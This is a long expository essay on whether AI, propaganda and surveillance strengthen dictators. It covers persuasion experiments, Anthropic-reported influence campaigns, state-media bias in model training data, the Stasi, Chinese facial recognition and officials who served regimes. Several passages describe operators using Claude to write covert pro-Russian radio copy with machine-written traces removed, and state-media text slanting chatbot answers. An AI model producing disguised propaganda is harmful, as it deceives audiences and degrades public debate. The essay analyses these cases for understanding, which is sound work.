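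Users also rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted stronger effects would have to bias its assistant more heavily, and would risk driving customers away. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok illustrated the danger in May 2025, when it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including some about baseball.

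A dictator has less to fear from dissatisfied customers, because he can block competing products. He can also train a model to persuade, while Velez and his colleagues changed only a model's instructions. He could openly require students or civil servants to hold long political conversations with a state chatbot, which would bring conditions closer to those in the laboratory. But people who know the state can read their answers have good reason to pretend to be convinced. The experiments were done in democracies, where participants could safely disagree, so they provide little evidence of how well this would work.

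### Who gets an audience

AI-made propaganda campaigns have the same difficulty finding an audience. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether those campaigns affect public opinion. The nine campaigns that Anthropic described in September 2026 give some idea of how far such material spreads. The company rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six.

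Many of the campaigns produced a lot of content that hardly anyone read. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites and promoted them with more than 300 X accounts. Most of the articles drew little visible response, and the campaign reached only Category Two. A Kenyan operator who ordered political tweets in batches of 50 stayed in Category One.

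Only the Russian campaign in the Central African Republic reached Category Four. Its staff contracts required loyalty to the president. The organiser used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital, Bangui. He told the model to work in pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and to remove anything that made the text look machine-written. He also got airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner, found that the company had created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017, so the campaign had an audience years before it used Claude.

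Four accounts that served Russian state media also had the advantage of working for organisations that already had journalists, equipment and an audience. Each used Claude to do a sub-editor's work. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to write articles that appeared on established Russian outlets. Anthropic traced some of the accounts' output to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and some to copy that went out on air.

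The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, and nobody has tested whether listeners in Bangui changed their minds. The comparison is also a little unfair to the covert campaigns, since Anthropic shut some of them down before they could build a following. But a larger sample would probably show a similar pattern, because the number of people a campaign persuades is roughly its audience multiplied by the share it persuades. Audiences can differ by a factor of a thousand, while the best combination of methods in Hackenburg's study was less than twice as effective as an average conversation. For example, a fake news site that persuaded 10% of 2,000 readers would win over 200 people, while a national station that persuaded 1% of two million listeners would win over 20,000.

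This suggests that Montesinos spent his money sensibly when he bribed television stations. It also suggests a limit to how much AI can help a ruler manage public opinion. AI can replace many of the people who write his propaganda, but it can't give him a television network whose owner won't sell. Even with the network, he may lose support by broadcasting to people who strongly disagree with him, as the Nazis did in some German towns.

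### State media and what chatbots say

A government can also affect what foreign chatbots say without owning or hacking them. Language models learn largely from internet text, so a state that controls its press can supply much of their training material in the country's language. Zuckerman's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* describes a *Nature* study, "State media control influences large language models", that looked for this effect, mainly with Chinese media.

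The researchers found that text from Chinese state media was more than ten times as common in collections of AI training documents as text from Chinese Wikipedia or the encyclopedia of the Chinese company Baidu. Models of all kinds, including the American models Claude and ChatGPT, repeated propaganda phrases and gave answers about Chinese politics that favoured the government, especially when users asked in Chinese. The bias also spread to Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, and to some extent to English.

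Chinese state media have published enormous amounts of text for domestic reasons, and developers collected it because models improve with more data. No official had to instruct these companies, and probably nobody in Beijing planned the result. Developers could give such text less weight in training, but they would first have to identify it, which is harder once other websites have copied it without naming the source. Malaysia Pulse, a fake news site in one of Anthropic's cases, copied articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets in this way.

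The study shows that the answers are slanted, but not that readers believe them. Velez's experiment gives reasons for doubt, because few people ask chatbots about politics. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. But someone who asks a chatbot what happened at a protest has chosen the subject, may know little about it and wants an answer. A slanted reply may therefore influence them more than a passing remark about basic income would, and they have less reason to suspect it, since the chatbot's maker isn't trying to persuade anybody.

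The ruler may end up misinformed too. Yang found that censorship makes AI worse at recognising dissent, and a model trained on years of state media could have a similar weakness. If an official asked it what people think of a policy, part of its answer would come from the government's own newspapers.

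## Does surveillance keep rulers in power?

People whom propaganda doesn't convince may still obey if they think the state is watching them. Surveillance can lead to more arrests, less protest or longer rule, but one of these doesn't guarantee another. Arrests may double because the police have better cameras or because there are twice as many dissidents. A capital can go years without protests while the ruler's generals plan to remove him. Most research deals with arrests or protest, which researchers can count by county and year. There is less data on how long rulers last, because each dictatorship falls only once.

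### What the Stasi cost in people

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, shows how much labour close surveillance required when people did nearly all of it. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informers, according to the Stasi Records Archive (BStU). In a country of about 16.4 million people, that was one full-time employee for every 180 people, or about one employee or informer for every 59.

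DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) traces the figure of 189,000 Stasi informers to the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who raised an earlier estimate of 174,000. He estimated that 620,000 people had informed for the Stasi at some point in its history. Most informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. Stasi officers usually turned away volunteers. They chose their informers themselves and met them regularly in secret, so every report took up an officer's time as well as an informer's.

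Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, measured how Stasi surveillance affected East Germans after their state had collapsed. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched counties would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that already differed. Across all counties, people from heavily watched places were slightly more trusting than others.

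The three economists got round this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a Stasi district border. Each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory, and some relied on informers far more than others, while the central government ran almost everything else in East Germany. To exclude purely local reasons for recruiting informers, the economists predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district. They then used a household survey to follow people until 2010, classifying them by where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell.

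The average county had 38 active informers for every 10,000 people. An extra 14 per 10,000, which is one standard deviation, lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 standard deviations and monthly income by €84, or 5% to 6%. It also reduced the share of people who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points. Interest in politics was already lower just after reunification, while the loss of income appeared only in the mid-1990s. This fits the economists' explanation that distrust came first and later harmed people's careers, partly because they got less education.

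The method assumes that neighbouring counties would otherwise have been alike. Lichter and colleagues found no significant differences in industry, population or voting in 1933, but they couldn't directly check whether levels of trust had been similar, because nobody had surveyed trust before the Stasi existed.

Distrust helps a ruler somewhat, because people who suspect their friends are less likely to plan a protest with them. But it also makes the country poorer, which reduces tax revenue and gives people more to complain about.

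### Why the Stasi didn't save East Germany

The Stasi's full-time staff was unusually large, even for the Soviet bloc. Yet the communist governments of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia lost power at around the same time as East Germany's, which suggests something they had in common mattered more than the size of the secret police. All four had depended on the Soviet Union. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but by 1989 Soviet leaders were no longer willing to send them.

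Informers are most useful for finding the few people who organise opposition, and less useful once ordinary people stop hiding what they think. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands left. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The police couldn't arrest them all, however good their files were, and nobody in authority ordered them to shoot. People watching the march could also see how many others shared their views, which fear of informers had helped to hide.

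Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, left office on 7 November 1989, two days before the Wall fell. Civil rights activists occupied a Stasi office in Erfurt on 4 December, and crowds stormed the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. By then the staff had destroyed many of the files.

This collapse doesn't prove that the surveillance was useless. The regime lasted 36 years after the 1953 uprising, perhaps partly because the Stasi broke up opposition groups while they were small. We can't know how much difference this made, because we can't observe how long East Germany would have lasted without the Stasi.

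### More arrests and slower welfare growth in China

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that digital surveillance changes how a dictator divides his money between repressing opponents and buying support. If he can't tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints, he will often arrest the wrong people, so he does better to offer welfare to everybody. That won't win over his committed opponents, but it may keep the others from protesting, and a successful protest usually needs both groups. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

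Xu tested this using the Golden Shield Project, a police system that reached different Chinese counties at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If blacklisted petitioners booked tickets to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Xu compared how spending and arrests changed in counties with and without each phase.

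Where the police had completed the first phase, security spending rose by between 4% and 12%, depending on the statistical model. The figure covers all spending by local security bodies, so some of the rise may be the cost of running the system. The number of recorded political prisoners almost doubled in the counties with the new cameras, though the increase was only about 0.1 prisoners per county per year, or roughly 63 a year across all 660 counties. The database Xu used is incomplete, so the true increase was probably larger.

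Welfare spending kept growing, but more slowly. A county with the system spent about 29 million yuan more on security than one without it, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. If counties had only been finding money for the police, the reductions would have roughly matched the extra security spending, but they were considerably larger. This supports the theory that officials felt less need to buy support.

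By 2017, police in counties with cameras were arresting no more dissidents than police in other counties. They may already have jailed most of the dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to avoid detection. Xu couldn't tell which from his data. A ruler would welcome the first explanation but worry about the second.

Arrest figures also leave out less visible punishments. Xu gives the example of Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. The government circulated the names through the bureaucracy in a simple computer program called Maisanta. The earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5%.

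Police in Moscow have used the metro's cameras to catch people who threatened nobody, as well as protesters. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police stopped him about a week later, and a court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia hadn't explained how the police identified him, and the European court accepted that they had used facial recognition. An arrest like this shows that police can use the cameras to find someone, but it is little help in judging whether the cameras prevent larger protests.

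### Whether facial recognition reduces protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared unrest in China with local governments' purchases from facial recognition companies. They used 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from international news feeds.

When unrest in a prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. One order, from a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

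Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture. If police AI works, weather that favours unrest should lead to less unrest where the police already have more AI.

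The results fit this prediction. The effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller where the police had one standard deviation more AI. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools.

The estimate of a quarter has a wide margin of error, from almost zero to about half. Although the police can't control the weather, they choose how much AI to buy, so some other difference between prefectures might explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues checked several possibilities, including past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion, and found that none explained it. They also defined unrest broadly. About a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threat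 to boycott something. The pattern was similar for each type of event.

Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

Buying AI also changed police hiring. A year later, departments were recruiting significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Facial recognition apparently did some of the patrol officers' work but still required people to analyse its output. The data predate today's language models, which can do part of that analysis too.

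Suppliers also gained. Two years after its first contract with police in a restive prefecture, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Many were for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. A police contract gives a company money and access to large amounts of data, and the company can use what it learns in other products. Repression in one Chinese city can therefore help a company develop a system that it later sells to a foreign ruler.

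### The people behind China's cameras

Beraja and colleagues don't believe that AI is the main source of China's political stability. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* that Chinese authoritarianism owes less to facial recognition than to the people who work for a Leninist surveillance state, according to Cheung's (2024) introduction to an interview with him.

In China Leadership Monitor, Pei calls "labor and organization" the backbone of China's surveillance system. The authorities track "Key Individuals", including repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. Technology has many blind spots, so local officials and informants have to check where these people are. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Sentinel State*, the party also reaches into businesses, universities and neighbourhood associations, and sends people to knock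 on doors and intimidate its targets.

WBUR's *Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), a radio interview with Pei, mentions estimates of up to 16 million informants, including students and taxi drivers. That would be about 1.1% of China's population, nearly the same as the share of East Germans who informed for the Stasi in its last years. The comparison is rough, because 16 million is the top of the range and some informants may rarely report anything.

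Pei's account conflicts with Xu's claim that today's dictatorships seldom use human informers on a large scale. Xu writes that they avoid it because it damages trust and economic growth and creates a bureaucracy that could threaten the ruler. If Pei is right, China has accepted the damage and the risk, and has added digital surveillance to its informers.

Their evidence on the technology's effects is easier to reconcile. The police could learn from the Golden Shield that a petitioner had bought a ticket, but an officer still had to stop him. The fall in unrest that Beraja and his co-authors found likewise occurred in a country that already had a powerful police force and party, so it doesn't show what the same cameras would do without them.

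Newer AI could make the informants more useful. In an invented example, if each of 16 million informants sent in one report a month and a clerk needed five minutes to read each report, the reading would occupy about 8,300 full-time clerks. A language model could do most of that reading and might link reports from three different streets that described the same meeting.

### Cameras for export

Buying Chinese cameras doesn't give a government a party with millions of informants. The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026) covers 11 countries whose governments have together spent more than $2 billion on Chinese systems that recognise faces and number plates: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Nigeria spent over $470 million of this, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese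 surveillance tech* (2026).

The total is only a little over $3 for each of the roughly 600 million people in these countries. If Nigeria wanted as many full-time secret police per person as East Germany had, it would need about 1.3 million of them, and their salaries would cost far more than the cameras. Governments can also borrow the money. ADF Magazine describes large Chinese loans that require the borrower to buy Chinese technology and services. An earlier study by the Institute of Development Studies found that Nigeria had spent at least $2.7 billion on surveillance technology of all kinds, some of it from American, Israeli, Australian and European companies rather than Chinese ones.

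Sellers promote the systems as a way to reduce crime, which is a serious problem in many of these cities. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the March study, discusses their other uses in a CIVICUS interview, *AI* (2026). Its headline refers to monitoring dissent and consolidating state control. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) goes further and argues that tyranny in Africa used to require informants and secret police but now increasingly relies on software bought on credit.

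Spending figures can't show that software has replaced informants. A camera that matches faces to a watchlist helps the police only if somebody keeps the list up to date. A ministry with unreliable electricity or a badly kept population register may get little from equipment that works well in Shanghai.

Some governments that bought these systems have still lost power. Voters removed the governing party in Zambia in 2021, and in Senegal and Mauritius in 2024. This is weak evidence, because some of the equipment may have arrived after the vote and all three countries had competitive elections. Cameras can help a government intimidate its opponents, but they can't easily keep it in office if it loses an honest count.

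### Bulk data in democracies

Democracies also collect data on many people whom nobody suspects of anything. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress restricted this bulk collection in the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Xu contrasts that restriction with the steady growth of digital surveillance in dictatorships.

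The security argument for collecting data in bulk is that an agency often doesn't know in advance whom it will need to investigate. If it learns a suspected bomber's phone number today, stored records can show whom he called last month. David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined about 60 case studies for his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016). He found a proven operational case for intercepting communications in bulk, for collecting communications records in bulk and for holding large sets of personal data.

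The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American federal agency, reached a more mixed conclusion in 2014. It couldn't find one terrorist threat to the United States in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, but it judged a separate programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, to be valuable. So bulk data can be valuable for one purpose and nearly worthless for another. The public learned this because the board could read secret files and publish its conclusions, which a dictator has little reason to allow.

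A shortage of analysts has kept agencies from looking closely at most of the people whose data they lawfully hold. Cheap AI agents could remove much of this protection without any change in the law. An agency could use them to find a terrorist cell sooner, but a later government could also use them to find its critics.

### Longer rule

The Chinese studies can't show whether surveillance lengthens a ruler's time in power, because every county in China has the same ruler. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, because rulers who feel threatened probably buy more surveillance, just as prefectures with more unrest do. The rulers who use it most might therefore lose power more often, even if it helped them keep it.

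Protest also removes fewer dictators than regime insiders do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. If surveillance had prevented half of those uprisings, it would have saved about one in 20 of these leaders. The true share might be higher, since a large protest sometimes persuades the generals to abandon a ruler.

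Xu suggests that surveillance may indirectly reduce the danger of a military takeover. A ruler who stops protests before they start depends less on soldiers to put them down, which gives the army less power over him. Xu leaves testing this idea to later research.

A ruler could also watch insiders. A system like Mali's phone-interception platform can produce a file on a general as easily as one on a student. But the officers who run it might learn of a plot before the ruler does and join it, so the ruler again faces a trade-off between loyalty and competence when choosing them.

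## Have specialists restrained rulers or served them?

Forethought's warning about replacing officials with AI rests on the assumption that people's reluctance to follow wrongful orders has restrained rulers. The histories of psychologists, registrars and political advisers give this only limited support. In the best-documented cases, most specialists did what the ruler wanted, and some offered help that nobody had demanded.

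These histories probably make specialists look worse than they were. If a ruler never ordered a programme because he expected his staff to refuse or leak it, historians will find almost no trace of it, whereas programmes that went ahead left files and victims. Historians therefore know much more about why people served than about how often rulers held back because they expected refusal.

### Psychology's rise under the Nazis

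In 1933 German psychology was a small academic subject with few jobs outside the universities. The new government dismissed Jewish academics and open opponents, which removed many of the people most likely to object to what followed. The armed forces then gave the remaining psychologists work, mainly in choosing officers. According to Ulfried Geuter's history of the profession, this demand brought university departments more support and led to standard training courses. In 1938 Max Simoneit, the scientific director of military psychology, wrote that the subject became really important only when it supplied diagnoses for the state. In 1941 the state introduced a diploma examination, which made psychology a recognised profession.

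According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Geuter's book and a similar one by Geoffrey Cocks on psychotherapy both show that these disciplines advanced because they stressed their usefulness to the regime and volunteered compromises. If so, fear explains fairly little of what their members did.

Choosing officers is very different from helping the police to break dissidents, and armies in democracies also used psychologists to choose officers. But psychologists now owed their posts to the state, so anyone who objected to the regime's aims also put his colleagues' livelihoods at risk. Their usefulness gave them no lasting leverage over the regime either, and the air force and the army closed their psychological services in 1942, a year after the examination began.

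### The Stasi's "operative psychology"

East Germany's ruling party built its politics around the collective and had little room for a science of the individual. Only four universities had psychology departments, and applicants needed loyalty to the state as well as good grades. In Münch's *Psychology for the Stasi* (2020), the psychologist Uwe Wolfradt explains how the Stasi, the secret police, still found a use for psychology. In the 1970s the Stasi's academy, near Potsdam, began teaching "operative psychology". Officers learned to work out what dissidents thought and felt so they could influence, expose or wear them down. They also used psychology to assess possible informers.

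Much of this served *Zersetzung* (literally "decomposition"), the covert disruption of a person's life. The Stasi set out rules for it in Directive 1/76 and then taught them to its staff. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, describes the aim as destroying people's self-confidence by making them feel insecure and disappointed or by disgracing them in public. Officers spread rumours and harassed people anonymously. Sometimes they made the victim look like an informer, so that his friends abandoned him. Victims could almost never prove who was responsible.

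It is hard to say how many psychologists knowingly helped the Stasi. Its academy worked under strict secrecy and never officially belonged to the East German university system, according to the University of Potsdam's *The Academy of Law of the Ministry for State Security*. The academy sent some of its students to ordinary universities such as Jena, where their classmates didn't know who they were. Wolfradt assumes that the universities' directors knew, but believes that only a few lecturers understood how the Stasi was using what they taught. Lecturers who didn't know they were teaching personality assessment to Stasi officers had no chance to refuse.

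Other academics worked more closely with the state. Friedhart Klix, who headed psychology at Humboldt University in Berlin and was highly regarded in the West, worked with the Stasi in connection with his post. Ash (2022) recounts in *Psychology and the fall of Communism* that Klix took early retirement after German unification to avoid dismissal. Wieser (2025) describes in *Confessing in the GDR* how criminologists and forensic psychologists at the same university studied interrogation, from preparing for it to forming a final picture of the suspect's personality.

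Covert repression could harm its victims for decades. *Specific challenges of researching stress in the context of quiet political repression* cites studies in which it damaged their mental and physical health about as much, and for about as long, as political imprisonment did. Wolfradt cautions that such measures were relatively rare among the Stasi's operations.

Some of the same knowledge helped the opposition. The psychologist and writer Jürgen Fuchs protested in 1976 when the government expelled the songwriter Wolf Biermann. The Stasi arrested Fuchs, and after the authorities expelled him too, he published a record of his interrogations in West Germany. Wieser's *Zur Regulation des Aussageverhaltens* describes a group of women who met in East Berlin in late 1983 to prepare for questioning. They had accounts by former political prisoners, published in the West and smuggled back, and they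 practised by role play. The Stasi's methods worked best on people who didn't recognise them, so anyone who described them from a safe place did the Stasi some harm.

### Soviet psychiatrists and their foreign colleagues

Soviet psychiatrists helped the state lock up dissidents by declaring them mentally ill. This suited the authorities because a patient, unlike a defendant, had no public trial and no fixed date of release. An influential school in Moscow, led by Andrei Snezhnevsky, used the diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", a slowly developing illness whose signs could be very mild and could include a stubborn wish to reform society. Some psychiatrists who had learned this theory probably believed their own diagnoses, so their consciences gave them no reason to refuse.

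The Soviet authorities severely punished psychiatrists who objected to declaring dissidents mentally ill. In 1971 Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist in Ukraine, helped to write a report concluding that Petro Grigorenko, a general who had become a dissident, was sane. A court sentenced Gluzman to seven years in a labour camp and three in exile. Anatoly Koryagin, who examined dissidents for an unofficial commission in Moscow, went to prison in 1981. Neither man could stop the practice, because the authorities had plenty of other psychiatrists. But their findings reached colleagues abroad, who were qualified to judge whether the official diagnoses made sense.

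The World Psychiatric Association condemned the Soviet abuses in 1977. By early 1983 several national societies wanted to suspend or expel the Soviet society at that summer's congress in Vienna, but the Soviet society resigned before they could vote. The association readmitted it in 1989, after Soviet delegates acknowledged that psychiatrists had abused their profession for political reasons.

The admission came six years after the resignation, and the state went on confining dissidents for much of that time. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted better relations with the West and released political prisoners of many kinds, so it is hard to tell what the psychiatrists' pressure achieved on its own. That pressure probably mattered more to Soviet doctors who wanted recognition abroad than to the KGB, the secret police. It also gave Gorbachev's reformers a specific embarrassment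 to remove.

Historians have looked for evidence that East Germany systematically used psychiatry against political opponents, but *In the shadow of the parades*, a study of East German psychiatry, notes that there is still none. There were other abuses, such as admitting mentally ill people to hospital, or keeping them there, without a medical reason around the time of public events. East German psychiatrists may have been less willing than Soviet ones, or the Stasi may have preferred other methods.

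### American psychologists and interrogation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, designed the CIA's brutal interrogation programme, and the agency paid their company $81 million. Other psychologists advised military interrogators at the Guantánamo Bay prison camp. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association decided that such work could be ethical. Most of its voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence services.

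In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association both told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would try to use psychologists instead of psychiatrists. The doctors' refusal therefore changed who advised the interrogators but didn't end the advice.

In 2015 David Hoffman, a lawyer hired by the American Psychological Association to investigate, reported that the association's ethics director and other officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep its ethical guidance loose enough not to restrict what the department was already doing. Hoffman thought their main motive was to win favour with the department, a major employer of psychologists. Several of the people he named reject his findings, and some sued for defamation.

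A month after the report came out, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations, and the military then sharply reduced their role at Guantánamo. The ban therefore had an effect, but it came six years after President Obama ended the CIA programme. Unlike Gluzman, the psychologists who had campaigned against the 2005 decision could publish what they knew, drew press coverage, and were not sent to a labour camp.

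### Lentz, Carmille and the population registers

An analyst can't find people for a ruler without records of who they are and where they live. In the 1930s the head of Dutch statistics, H. W. Methorst, promoted a register that would follow everybody "from cradle to grave", to simplify administration and improve social research. Jacob Lentz worked out much of the practical side, including a personal index card for each resident, according to DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*. Germany invaded in May 1940, and by early 1941 Lentz, who had succeeded Methorst as head of population registration, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a survey of how governments have misused population data, finds that these registers and the matching identity cards played an important part in the arrests that preceded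 deportation.

The Nazis and their helpers killed 73% of Dutch Jews, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. About 140,000 Jews lived in the Netherlands, so roughly 67,000 fewer would have been killed there at the French rate.

Many accounts contrast Lentz with René Carmille, who ran France's statistical service under the Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany. Carmille was a senior army official and an enthusiast for punch cards, which were then used to store data. According to the magazine Significance, he had proposed a twelve-digit identity number in 1934. Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust* credits him with sabotaging a census by ensuring that his machines never recorded who was Jewish. Carmille also secretly used his service to prepare to mobilise French soldiers against the Germans, who arrested him in 1944. He died in the Dachau concentration camp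 the next year.

Seltzer and Anderson are much more critical of Carmille, listing him among the officials who took advantage of the occupation to propose large new data collections, which put vulnerable people at further risk. Both accounts may be right. Carmille had wanted a national numbering system for years before the war, and he could have pursued it eagerly while obstructing one terrible use of it. Seltzer and Anderson make the same criticism of Gunnar Jahn, the head of Norwegian statistics, who was also a leading figure in the resistance and was imprisoned by the Germans. Even officials as brave as these could protect people only while they stayed in charge of the data.

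Carmille's obstruction can't account for most of the difference between the two countries. The Paris police had their own card index of Jews, compiled from a registration in 1940, and used it in the mass arrests of July 1942. Other conditions also favored Jews in France. It was a large country with mountains and with borders on Spain and Switzerland, and German troops didn't occupy the south until November 1942. Its government readily handed over foreign Jews but became more reluctant to hand over French citizens after churchmen protested. A Nazi civil administration with a strong SS presence ruled the Netherlands directly. The country was flat and crowded, with German-held territory across every land border, and most of its Jews lived in Amsterdam.

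A comparison within the Netherlands gives better evidence that the register mattered. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, even though hiding was presumably harder for newcomers. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. Both groups faced the same occupiers in the same terrain, so differences between France and the Netherlands can't explain the gap. But the refugees had already seen what the Nazis did and may have gone into hiding sooner as a result, so the comparison may exaggerate the register's effect.

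Lentz's work was very hard to undo. Dutch resisters attacked the Amsterdam registry in March 1943, and the Germans executed twelve people for it. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the identity card records, but most of the deportations had already taken place. If Lentz had stalled in 1940, the Germans would probably have found somebody else, but few people knew the system as well as he did, and a delay of months would have mattered.

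Officials in democracies have helped in similar ways. The US Census Bureau published its first special figures on Japanese Americans two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. It then gave the army maps showing how many lived on each city block, and sent one of its most senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to help remove them. The government interned more than 100,000 people. Census law forbade the bureau to reveal information about individuals, and in 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had found no definitive evidence that it had done so. They later discovered that it had released some names during the war. But a statistician could obey the law and still do most of the harm, because even without names, the maps showed soldiers where Japanese Americans lived.

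### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos, President Fujimori's adviser and intelligence chief in Peru, kept receipts, made the people he paid sign contracts, and secretly filmed them taking the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid different people between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to get Fujimori elected to a third term.

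| | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000–$20,000 | under $300,000 | 10 of 69 |
| Senior judges | $5,000–$10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court |
| Television owners | $500,000–$1.5 million, where he paid in cash | over $3 million | every widely watched channel |

A television owner typically received about a hundred times as much as a politician or a judge. The total for judges is partly a guess because many of their receipts are missing, but the gap is so large that this hardly affects the comparison.

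The last column explains much of the difference. If a ruler needs *k* people out of *n*, they can stop him only if more than *n* − *k* refuse. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more votes for a majority, so at least 60 of the 69 opposition members would have had to turn Montesinos down. Fifty honest politicians could have refused, and Fujimori could still have gained his majority. But a single popular channel that reported the truth could undo what Montesinos had bought from all the others, so each owner could demand a high price.

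McMillan and Zoido also argue that television mattered more than the courts. When an offence is broadcast, everyone learns about it and knows that everyone else has too, so people who would protest only in company can expect others to join them. They argue that controlling the courts was worthless to Montesinos unless he also controlled the media, but worth having once he did.

The size of the bribes is not a decisive measure of which check on power matters most. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month wouldn't have tempted them, although several were badly in debt. The courts and Congress had also been weakened by 1998. Fujimori had closed Congress and suspended the constitution in 1992, and by 1997 his government could dismiss 73% of the country's judges at will. Judges with no job security can be bribed cheaply, so the prices might be quite different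 in a country with strong courts and secure judges.

Some people refused. Baruch Ivcher, the television magnate who lost his citizenship, said he had earlier turned down an offer of $19 million to let the government veto his news programmes. Montesinos took his channel, but people demonstrated in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government. The newspaper *El Comercio* also stayed independent. It was financially healthy, and one family had controlled it since 1898. Montesinos dismissed its print run of 80,000 as too small to worry about. The family also owned Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers.

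In September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, obtained a tape from Montesinos's office that showed Montesinos paying another politician to change sides. Olivera played it at a press conference, and Channel N broadcast it repeatedly until the bribed channels felt they had to show it too. Fujimori soon fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Montesinos had made his tapes to protect himself. They proved other people's guilt, so even Fujimori couldn't safely dismiss him. He was the kind of adviser who endangers a ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model.

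### Why people served

Seltzer and Anderson considered several motives for the officials who misused population data: ideology, patriotism, obedience or fear, bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal. In the twentieth-century cases, opportunism and zeal seemed to matter most. An opportunist sees that a war or an occupation will get his office the budget it has wanted, while a zealot wants the most complete register in Europe and doesn't think hard about who will use it. Officials such as Lentz and Dedrick were highly respected in their fields.

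These judgements cover only a handful of people, whom the two researchers don't present as representative. Motives are also difficult to infer from official papers, because someone may write an enthusiastic memorandum out of fear.

Scharpf and Gläßel avoided this difficulty in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* by studying the career records of all 4,287 army officers from whom Argentina's secret police could recruit between 1975 and 1983. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the unit at the centre of the military dictatorship's kidnappings, torture and killings. The army promoted officers largely on merit and forced out those it repeatedly passed over, so a cadet who did badly at the academy could expect a short career.

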